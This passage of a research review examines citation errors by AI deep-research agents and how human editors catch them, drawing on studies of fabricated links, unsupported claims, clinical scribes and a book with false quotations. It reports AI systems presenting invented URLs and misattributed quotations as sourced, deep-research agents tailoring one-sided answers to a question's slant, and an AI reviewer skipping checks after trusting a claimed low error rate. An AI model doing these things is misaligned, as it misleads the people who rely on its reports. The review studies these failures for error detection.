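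Hirsch and colleagues tested the automatic method by having people classify 50 AI-Q sentences. Two annotators labelled each sentence and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A third settled their disagreements. The automatic label matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences. People and the method also picked the same supporting passages, which the backward search depends on, 75% of the time. This level of agreement is enough to show that multi-page notes are far less reliable than excerpts, but not to settle small differences. The method also skips tables, where a report often puts its figures.

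### Two small repairs

The diagnosis suggested two easy changes, which Hirsch and colleagues tried separately on 50 tasks. In one, they gave the orchestrator the excerpts from the pages cited in the researcher's notes instead of the notes themselves. In the other, they added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
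|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Excerpts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Citation precision measures whether the citations on a sentence belong there. Neither change noticeably affected the general quality score. The five-point gain in recall is only slightly larger than the estimates' standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so it could be partly luck. About three in ten sentences that needed support still lacked it.

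The instruction also shifted errors from one type to another. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%. Incomplete citations and reliance on uncited input must therefore have made up a larger share of the errors. The orchestrator now cited sources for nearly everything, which is useful only if the citations are correct.

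Replacing notes with excerpts seems the more promising fix for a human team, because the next reader sees the source's own words instead of a summary that may be wrong. But an excerpt can still leave out an important condition, as the Ellersby snippet shows.

### Links that never existed

Hirsch and colleagues discarded invented web addresses before measuring support, whereas Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) set out to count them in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They requested every cited address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy of the page, and otherwise concluded that the page had probably never existed.

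Across ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 5 to 18% of the links were dead, and by this test 3 to 13% had never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which cited an average of 113 links per question, had the highest rate of links that had never existed, at 13.3%. The rate was 3.5% for OpenAI Deep Research and about 3% for two older Claude models with web search, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

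The rate was 10.7% for deep research agents and 4.8% for ordinary models with search. This comparison needs some caution because it included only two agents, and Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. Taken alone, OpenAI's agent did better than the average of the ordinary models.

The archive test also counts a real page as invented if the archive never visited it. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, but this error pushes the estimates up, and rates for obscure sites may well be too high. One pattern does suggest that some models make up addresses. Four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Search Preview, had no stale links, meaning that none of their dead links had an archived copy. A search index normally contains some pages that have since died, so a model that copied its links from search results should occasionally cite one.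 Rao and colleagues suggest that agents may blend the patterns of several addresses they have seen into a plausible new one, though the researchers could not look inside the systems to confirm this.

Dead links are at least easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether an address works and whether an archived copy exists, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano was less successful because it kept proposing addresses that the checker had just rejected. The check was inconclusive for 10 to 20% of addresses, often because the site blocks automated visitors, but when the researchers opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 89% were accessible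 or merely blocked.

### Working links that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a working page that doesn't contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. A judge model assessed topic and support, and the researchers calibrated its factual verdicts by reviewing 50 to 100 of them.

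| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Given these figures, clicking a few links is weak verification. An editor who opens a link from GPT-5.4 and glances at the headline will nearly always find that the link works and the page seems relevant, but according to the judge, the page does not support the sentence about half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower than their predecessors in the table, so a newer model is not necessarily a safer choice. All the models here have since had successors.

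The last column may be too pessimistic. The software that paired claims with citations treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, which the writer may not have intended. It also tested each page separately, so two citations that each support half of a sentence can both fail, even though together they support all of it. The judge also had to mark a claim as failed when the judge was uncertain.

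Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, the agent could make. The cited page supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims with a maximum of 2 calls, 45.9% with 10, and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues explain the fall as information overload, with the model confusing more and more pages as it writes. Their pairing method could account for some of the fall, if longer searches lead to longer passages with more citations per sentence.

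This makes it hard to decide how long an agent should search. In the *DRNOISE* test, agents went wrong because they stopped searching too early, but here they cited less accurately after searching longer. It may help to separate searching from writing, with a broad search first and then a draft based on a short selection of excerpts.

### Matching each claim with every source

Checking only the cited page can show that it doesn't support a claim, but not whether another page in the evidence file does. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, separates claims that another source supports from claims that no source supports. It uses two tables of zeros and ones, in which each row is a claim and each column a source. The citation matrix $C$ has a 1 where the claim cites the source. The support matrix $F$ has a 1 where the source supports the claim, whether or not the claim cites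 it.

Suppose a draft about Ellersby makes three claims: ridership rose by 30% on three routes (from the evaluation), the transport director called the result "encouraging" (from a newspaper article), and car traffic fell (from the town council's web page).

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The draft cites the evaluation and the newspaper for the ridership claim, and both support it. It cites the evaluation for the director's remark, which appears only in the newspaper. For the traffic claim, it cites the council's page, but no source supports the claim.

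Multiplying the matrices cell by cell (written $\odot$) leaves a 1 only where a claim cites a source that supports it. The sums over all cells give two measures:

$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{\sum C\odot F}{\sum C}=\frac{2}{4}\qquad \text{citation thoroughness}=\frac{\sum C\odot F}{\sum F}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Half of the draft's citations are accurate, and they make up two-thirds of the citations it could correctly have made. Its citation recall is only one-third, because only the ridership claim is supported by the sources cited for it. Since these measures can differ this much, it helps to know which one a vendor or study has used. The matrices also show that the director's remark only needs a different link, while the traffic claim has no support anywhere in the evidence file.

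On 27 August 2025, the researchers took stock of public search and research tools on 303 questions. Citation accuracy among the deep research agents ranged from about 40 to 80%:

| System | Citation accuracy | Claims that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
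| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% |

GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored only 31.4%. (The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, which conflicts with its table.) The right-hand column needs more caution than the left because it covers only claims that a model had judged relevant to the question, while citation accuracy covers every citation. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, but almost none of the reports' relevant claims had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on claims that the judge considered irrelevant. GPT-5 made the support judgements, which correlated with human ones at 0.62 on 100 checks. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement.

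The researchers also measured one-sidedness, which no citation check can detect. They used 168 debate questions phrased to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against. GPT-5 Deep Research gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, Perplexity to 63.1%, Gemini to 80.1%, Copilot to 94.8% and You.com's ARI to none. When they asked GPT-5 Deep Research about the same debate twice, with wording that favoured opposite sides, it gave the answer favoured by the wording each time.

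Asking an AI why something cannot work skews the evidence it gathers. Even if the person requested only one side, an editor who later softens the conclusion will be working from that skewed evidence, possibly without having seen the question. Asking for the evidence for and against is an easy precaution.

### Errors that leave no mark on the final report

Suppose an agent researching Ellersby writes in an early note that the trial ended in 2023, when it actually ended in 2024. The agent then limits its searches to 2023 and misses the full evaluation. The final report doesn't mention the date, and every sentence in it may match its source, so someone checking only the report would find nothing wrong.

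*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors of this kind in the visible research logs of six agents, from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. The researchers split each log into individual claims and planned actions, then compared the claims with everything the agent had retrieved, and the actions with the user's question and the agent's earlier findings. Two people also reviewed 20 logs containing about 8,800 items, and the researchers used the reviewers' verdicts to refine the method.

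Between 10 and 15% of claims had no support in the retrieved documents, and another 7 to 21% cited the wrong ones. Agents also ignored parts of the question. For OpenAI's agent, 4% of the user's conditions had no action addressing them, while for Salesforce's it was 28%. A report that silently drops "full-time" from a question about full-time jobs can be accurate in every sentence and still answer the wrong question. (Grok does not show its planning, so the researchers could assess only part of its work.)

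These rates come from a deliberately hard test. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 to have no answer. Agents would presumably make fewer errors on ordinary questions.

Zhan and colleagues also used the logs to see which evidence agents left unused. They grouped similar passages and compared groups of about equal relevance to the question. Agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. A finding that only one source reports is therefore more likely to be left out than one that many pages repeat, which adds to the harm that copied articles do. Agents also used less of what they retrieved late in a run, even when it was more relevant than earlier material. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which false documents had the most influence just before writing.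 But those documents stated a ready-made conclusion, which an agent may adopt even at a stage when it ignores ordinary evidence.

### Does one failed step cause the next?

*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest figures for errors that carry forward. Its test, DEEPSYNTH, has 120 tasks that require an agent to find official data and calculate something from them, such as the number of months in each year from 2001 to 2020 when more people left New Zealand than arrived. Experts wrote the steps to each answer. On 40 tasks, the researchers scored every step taken by GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, and counted a step as failed if it scored below 50%. When one step failed, the next also failed 91 to 100% of the time.

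The figure cannot show that early retrieval failures cascade through the rest of the work, as Paul and colleagues conclude, because nearly every step failed anyway. The best average score for any model on the third step was 3.9%, so at least 92% of third steps must have failed by scoring below the 50% mark, whatever had happened before. The result would be much the same if the two steps had no influence on each other.

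There are other reasons for doubt. The final answers scored 17 to 20%, higher than any of the steps meant to lead to them, so the models must have reached some correct answers by a different route. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 also had no web access in this part of the study. GPT-5.2 had access and often found the right database, but could not open its interactive tables or spreadsheets. Its responses disclosed this, and a disclosed failure is much less dangerous to an editor than a wrong number presented confidently.

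A separate review of 32 tasks failed by OWL, an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1, is more informative about where errors occur. In 15 tasks, OWL did not reach the right source. In 16, it drew a wrong conclusion from information it had found, which better searching would not have fixed. A task could count in both groups.

Other evidence suggests that agents often recover. Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2 to 1.8% of planned actions clearly built on an earlier false claim. That count leaves out less clear cases, and one misdirected search can still make a report miss its most important source, but the low rate suggests that errors don't inevitably cascade. Yu and colleagues recorded technical mistakes by MiroThinker-30B, such as using the wrong tool or sending a malformed query. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, it made such mistakes in 72% of its steps yet answered 63% of the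 questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, it made them in only 25% of its steps but answered just 17% of the questions correctly.

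## Which errors people catch when they edit a draft

By the time a draft reaches an editor, it may contain broken links, altered quotations, unsupported claims and gaps, and she is much more likely to notice some of these than others. If the draft contains $n_k$ errors of kind $k$ and she catches a share $d_k$ of them, the number that survive is

$$s_k=n_k(1-d_k)$$

This is only bookkeeping, but it shows why editing changes the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose that a long AI-written report on Ellersby's free buses contains 25 errors. The editor tests the links and reads the text closely, but doesn't compare it with the sources. (The catch rates are invented, like the town.)

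| Kind of error | In the draft | Share caught | Left after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken citation | 6 | 90% | 0.6 |
| Altered quotation | 8 | 30% | 5.6 |
| Unsupported claim | 6 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Omission | 5 | 5% | 4.75 |
| All | 25 | 37% | 15.75 |

About 16 of the 25 errors remain after editing. Unsupported claims and omissions, which leave no sign in the text, rise from 44% of all errors to 61%, while broken citations fall from 24% to 4%. The draft has improved, but a reader who checks a few links will find almost nothing wrong and may trust the rest more than they should.

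The editor's corrections are also a poor guide to the errors that remain. If she catches a fraction $d_k$ of the errors of one kind and finds $f_k$, a rough estimate of the number remaining is $f_k(1-d_k)/d_k$. For example, if she catches 30% of wrong quotations and corrects two, the estimate is about five more. If she catches 5% of omissions and finds one, the estimate is 19 more.

A second editor with the same habits would still leave about 12 errors, even if her misses were independent of the first editor's. If the first editor instead opened every cited source, and so caught 90% of the altered quotations and unsupported claims, about 7 errors would remain, nearly 5 of them omissions.

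### Dictated notes and drafted messages

Doctors routinely approve text drafted by other people or by software, so medicine has some measurements of which errors they catch. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes that doctors at two American healthcare organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced a first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor who dictated it reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcripts of the recordings and compared all three versions with them.

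In the software's version, 63.6% of the notes contained at least one clinically significant error, one that could plausibly affect the patient's future care. This fell to 14.7% after the transcriptionists' corrections and 7.8% after the doctors' review. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools for clinical records, cites this fall as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference.

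Editing clearly reduces errors, but most of the reduction came from the transcriptionists, who verified the text against the recording. The doctors had been present at the events and had spoken the words themselves, an advantage that the editor of an AI-written report rarely has. Even so, 16 signed notes contained the marks that transcriptionists leave where a recording is unintelligible, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A quick read should have revealed the marks, so some doctors probably signed without reading.

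Catch rates varied with the kind of error, though much less than in the Ellersby example:

| Error | Software's version | Signed notes | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in place of the dictated words | 574 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Added words | 2,200 | 81 | 3.7% |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 133 | 4.7% |
| Wrong numbers | 214 | 10 | 4.7% |
| All errors | 8,161 | 328 | 4.0% |

The last column is approximate because people can also introduce errors when they correct a text. Missing words rose from 34.7% to 40.5% of the total. In one case, a doctor prescribed oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, and all three versions of the note left out "as needed". The resulting prescription looked ordinary but was for a different amount of the opioid.

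Doctors did far worse in an experiment with AI-written messages, which Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies to review and edit. Four of the replies contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a drug name, outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

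At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given error, and 35 to 45% sent the faulty draft replies unedited. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

These results fit the survival model only in part. Only five doctors flagged what was missing from the reply about the child, as expected for an omission. But if each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and the average miss rate was two-thirds, the catch rates must have been similar. The typo, though visible in the text, must have been missed nearly as often as the emergency. With four errors and 20 doctors, the experiment is too small to rank kinds of error. It also can't show how many of the same mistakes the doctors would have made when writing unaided.

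### What counts as an omission

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for a clinician to sign. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. The reviewers were AI models, so the audit measured what the scribes got wrong and which errors survived scrutiny by models, but not which errors clinicians catch when they sign.

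Claude Opus 5 checked the 565 notes using 12 separate sets of instructions. It proposed 13,678 errors and passed on the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then compared each of these with the note and the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements. This panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

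| Proposed error | Number | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 39 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Plan or possibility presented as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can easily confirm a wrong dose by comparing the number in the note with the number in the transcript. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and the panel usually decided that it did not. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 omissions that the panel had rejected. The model classified the missing fact as unimportant or not required in that type of note in 26 cases, and as present elsewhere in the note in 10. It classified only three rejections as mistaken, and a doctor who reviewed those three agreed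 with the panel.

Among proposed errors that the panel rated as highly important, it confirmed 15.3% of omissions and 15.7% of errors of all kinds. The low overall confirmation rate for omissions therefore comes mostly from judgements about importance. Editors have the same difficulty, because nearly every source contains something that a draft leaves out, and most of it should be left out. Unless an editor has decided beforehand what the report must cover, she has no standard for judging what is missing.

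The share of proposed errors that were confirmed depended heavily on the standard used to review them. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the proposed errors again, with a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. By comparison, adding the second model and the tiebreaker to the strict review changed the share confirmed by one percentage point. If human teams are at all similar, agreeing on what to correct will help them more than adding another reader.

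Two doctors also reviewed samples of the suspected errors without knowing the panel's verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors the panel had confirmed, but they also accepted as genuine all 13 they saw that the panel had rejected. Doctors may apply a more lenient standard than the panel did, or people who are given a list of suspected errors may tend to agree with it. The samples can't distinguish between these explanations.

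Some of the confirmed errors would be hard to notice without the transcript. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Another common error was turning "yesterday" into a specific calendar date. Fox and colleagues expect readers to overlook these dates because a precise date suggests careful work, but they did not test this.

People can notice omissions when they have the source in front of them. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, had 30 novices edit AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what a video shows. Most editors restored a conspicuous step that a draft had left out, but only one of 13 corrected a wrong angle. Here the omission was easier to catch than the false detail, presumably because the editors watched the missing step happen on screen. An editor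 who works from a finished report has no such view of what it leaves out. (AI reviewers also struggle with omissions: when Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the seven that every system missed were all omissions.)

### When checking pays

No editor can check everything, and sometimes she shouldn't try. Suppose that checking a whole draft costs $C$, an error that escapes costs $L$, and the draft contains an error with probability $p$. Skipping the check then costs $pL$ on average, so checking pays when

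$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives the example of a one-page brief with nine figures from company filings. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, or 27 minutes for all nine, and a wrong figure that reaches the client takes ten hours to deal with. The editor should therefore check every figure if more than $27/600=4.5\%$ of briefs, or about one in 22, contain an error.

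The rule assumes that checking finds every error and that correcting one takes no time. If checking finds only a share $d$ of the errors, the condition becomes $p>C/(dL)$. With the invented 5% catch rate for omissions, 27 minutes of rereading would be worthwhile only if the chance of an omission were above 90%. Rereading the draft is a bad way to look for omissions, however serious they are, and spending the same half hour on a new search would probably do more good.

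$C$ and $L$ often fall on different people. The editor spends the 27 minutes checking, while the client, or whoever has to fix the mistake, spends the ten hours. An editor who counts only her own time will check too little, even if her arithmetic is correct.

Lijo also applies this kind of accounting to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately gave management consultants a task that GPT-4, by now a very old model, handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60.0% of the time. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Unlike the doctors' experiment, this one had a control group, so it shows that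 access to the AI made people's answers worse. It doesn't show whether they trusted the AI too much or just didn't think the task was worth checking.

The error rate, $p$, is the hardest quantity to know. An editor who has stopped checking learns more about it only when a reader complains. Lijo calculates that an editor would have to check about 67 drafts and find no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 4.5%. The drafts have to be of the same kind, and the count presumably restarts when the model changes.

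### Why rarer errors may get less attention

As AI systems improve, checking will more often look like a waste of time. Lijo works out the consequences with a standard model of search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time that it takes to find. Each further minute finds less than the one before, and the editor should stop when another minute costs more than it saves. At that point, the probability that the draft still contains an error she hasn't found is

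$$q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{L-R}$$

where $R$ is the cost of correcting an error once found. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, correcting it takes 10, and an escaped one costs 600, then $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%.

The original error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If an improved AI system makes errors in 1% of drafts instead of 10%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to less than one, and 0.85% of drafts are still published with an error. A better system saves the editor time without making the published work more accurate, until its error rate falls below $q^\dagger$ and she has no reason to check. The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that each draft has at most one important error.

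How many errors an editor catches depends partly on whether she knows how often the system errs. If she thinks errors are a tenth as common as they are, she will check too little and miss up to ten times as many.

Lijo tested this kind of misplaced trust on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs with nine figures each and could look up the true ones. Lijo had put one wrong figure into 30% of the briefs. The prompt used the times from the 4.5% example. When it also gave the true error rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage.

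The reviewing model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error, so its judgement was not at fault. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

There is separate evidence that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this effect in people who label images. When abnormal blood cells are rare, labellers answer "no" more readily and overlook a larger share of them. Labellers who see the same low rate can also develop the same bias and miss the same cells. If this carries over to editing, a second editor will catch fewer of the errors the first one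 missed than if their misses were independent. However, the effect is best known from visual search, and comparing a sentence with a source is a rather different task.

Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But 4 of the 18 drafts, or 22%, contained a significant error. That is nearly five times Lijo's threshold, and an untreated blood clot is much worse than losing ten hours. Errors were therefore too common for rarity to explain the misses, although the doctors may have assumed they were rare.

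### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. People can show it even when they are busy and feel careful. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused an obvious failure, and sometimes had a silent defect that the available tests did not catch.

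Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed visibly, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. An editor who clicks every link and corrects the grammar may be in a similar position, because that work doesn't test whether the draft's claims are true.

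A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with an earlier interview in which one person told the researchers that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

This suggests a drawback of automatic repairs. Rao and colleagues showed that a simple program can remove nearly all dead links from a draft, which is worth doing. But a dead link is also one of the few signs of trouble an editor can see, and without it she may have less reason to doubt the sentence before it. Nobody seems to have tested this on editors. A team could compensate by giving the editor a list of the links the program replaced.

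Anchoring is a related problem, in which people's judgement stays too close to what they saw first. In the study by Do and colleagues, the wording of the AI draft could anchor novices' later edits, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies. Lower-quality drafts prompted more deletion and major rewriting, while better drafts saved time and effort. An error will therefore probably survive more often in a good draft, because the editor has no other reason to rewrite the sentence that contains it.

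Editors are especially prone to anchoring when they revise a draft's framing, because they start from the draft's account and adjust it. The editor of the Ellersby paragraph softened its verb but kept the number and the cause.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, but explanations alone could make them accept more answers, both right and wrong. On this evidence, a note that the system often attaches figures to the wrong source should help editors more than a banner that AI can make mistakes.

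### How often people open the sources

A citation helps catch an error only if someone follows it, and few people do. In a user study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, the highest rates of any system in the study. Participants were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

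The rate is lower still in ordinary web searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data and found that only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, led to a click on one of the summary's sources. People searching for a quick answer have little reason to check, so the figure is better evidence about readers than about editors. It suggests that few readers of a published article will check the sources behind an error.

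People describe their own checking habits more favorably. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking AI results, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. This doesn't strictly contradict the click data, because someone who checks one answer in fifty also checks "sometimes", and many people check by running a separate search instead of opening the cited source.

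About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people with this habit may not check when the only errors are hard to detect, such as unsupported claims and omissions. One respondent said they had checked at first but stopped after longer use made them more trusting. Stopping is reasonable if the early checks were numerous and thorough, but risky if the person only judged whether the answers sounded right.

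### Editors and analysts

Very little of this evidence comes from people who edit AI-gathered reports for a living. The participants were doctors, programmers, consultants, novice describers and members of the public. None of these studies measured how many altered quotations or unsupported claims a professional editor or an intelligence analyst finds in a draft. Professionals may do better because many are trained to ask where a statement came from, or they may do worse because they have deadlines and often edit outside their own subject.

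Kelley and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how people check AI output in ordinary use. Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but only six examined verification. Measuring reliance doesn't show whether a participant who accepted a false answer never opened the source or opened it and misread it, and people who make these two mistakes need different help.

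Published failures don't show what share of errors editors catch. Cases such as Rosenbaum's book, which the next section covers, prove that errors get past professional editing, but nobody counts the errors that editors caught in the same texts.

An organisation could estimate how often its editors catch each kind of error by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many they find. It would need a list of the planted errors so that someone could remove the rest before publication. As Lijo warns, planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones, so the estimates would probably be too high. They would still be better than the invented percentages for Ellersby, and would show whether editors mostly miss quotation errors, which they could catch by opening the sources, or omissions, which that check wouldn't reveal.

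## Errors that passed editing in journalism and books

### *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026, an imprint of BenBella Books published *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of what is real. Its author, Steven Rosenbaum, runs a nonprofit, the Sustainable Media Center. Five days after publication, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked him for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later, the Times reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it had reviewed.

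The Times found them largely by asking the people quoted. Four of them replied in The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*:

| Person quoted | What the book printed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing an AI model to a mirror | She never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two statements about emotion and truth, cited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* | Neither is in her book, and she considers both wrong |
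| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | Genuine words, cited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | She said them in a 2023 radio interview |
| Lee McIntyre, research fellow at Boston University | A two-part remark about efforts to undermine truth | The first part is accurate, but he did not say the second in those words |

Rosenbaum took responsibility and said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude to research, write and edit the book, as its acknowledgments disclosed. In May he said there were "a handful" of bad quotations. In October he put the number at 26 in his own account, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). The reporters had reviewed only some sections and had presumably found well under half of the 26.

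The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders challenged citations, and the early AI errors were easy to spot: dead links, false DOIs (permanent identifiers for academic papers) and quotations without a source. According to Rosenbaum, editing caught the obvious errors, but some that "read cleanly" survived. The survival model in the previous section predicts this pattern, but he doesn't say how many errors were caught, so the catch rates can't be calculated from his account.

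The 4,000 changes are also weaker evidence of checking than they seem, because tracked changes record only edits to the text. If a quotation has no tracked change, an editor may have compared it with its source and found it correct, or may never have checked it.

Rosenbaum adds a second explanation, which is that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been accurate when somebody checked it and false when the book went to print. The practical consequence is that a team should compare quotations with their sources after the last AI edit, even if it has already done so once. (A later section covers exact matching, which makes this cheap.)

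He has an interest in this explanation, because it implies that his research was sound until a tool corrupted it. It fits McIntyre's half-genuine remark better than the other cases. A tool that polishes quotations normally needs a real one to start from, but Swisher denies having said anything of the kind, and Barrett rejects the ideas as well as the words. Broussard's words were intact but attributed to the wrong source. These three cases look more like errors from research or drafting, where a model can supply a quotation or a book title from memory, though only dated drafts could settle it.

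Whether readers notice an error also depends on their expertise. Barrett objected that emotions are not reactions, that she tends to avoid the word "truth" in scientific contexts and that no signals are emotional or social in themselves. An editor trained in her field might have questioned the same passages, but a general editor had little reason to. Rosenbaum lists quotations without a source among the errors that were easy to catch, yet at least one with no visible source seems to have got through all five rounds, since Mullin's first question was whether he had a citation for the DARPA quotation.

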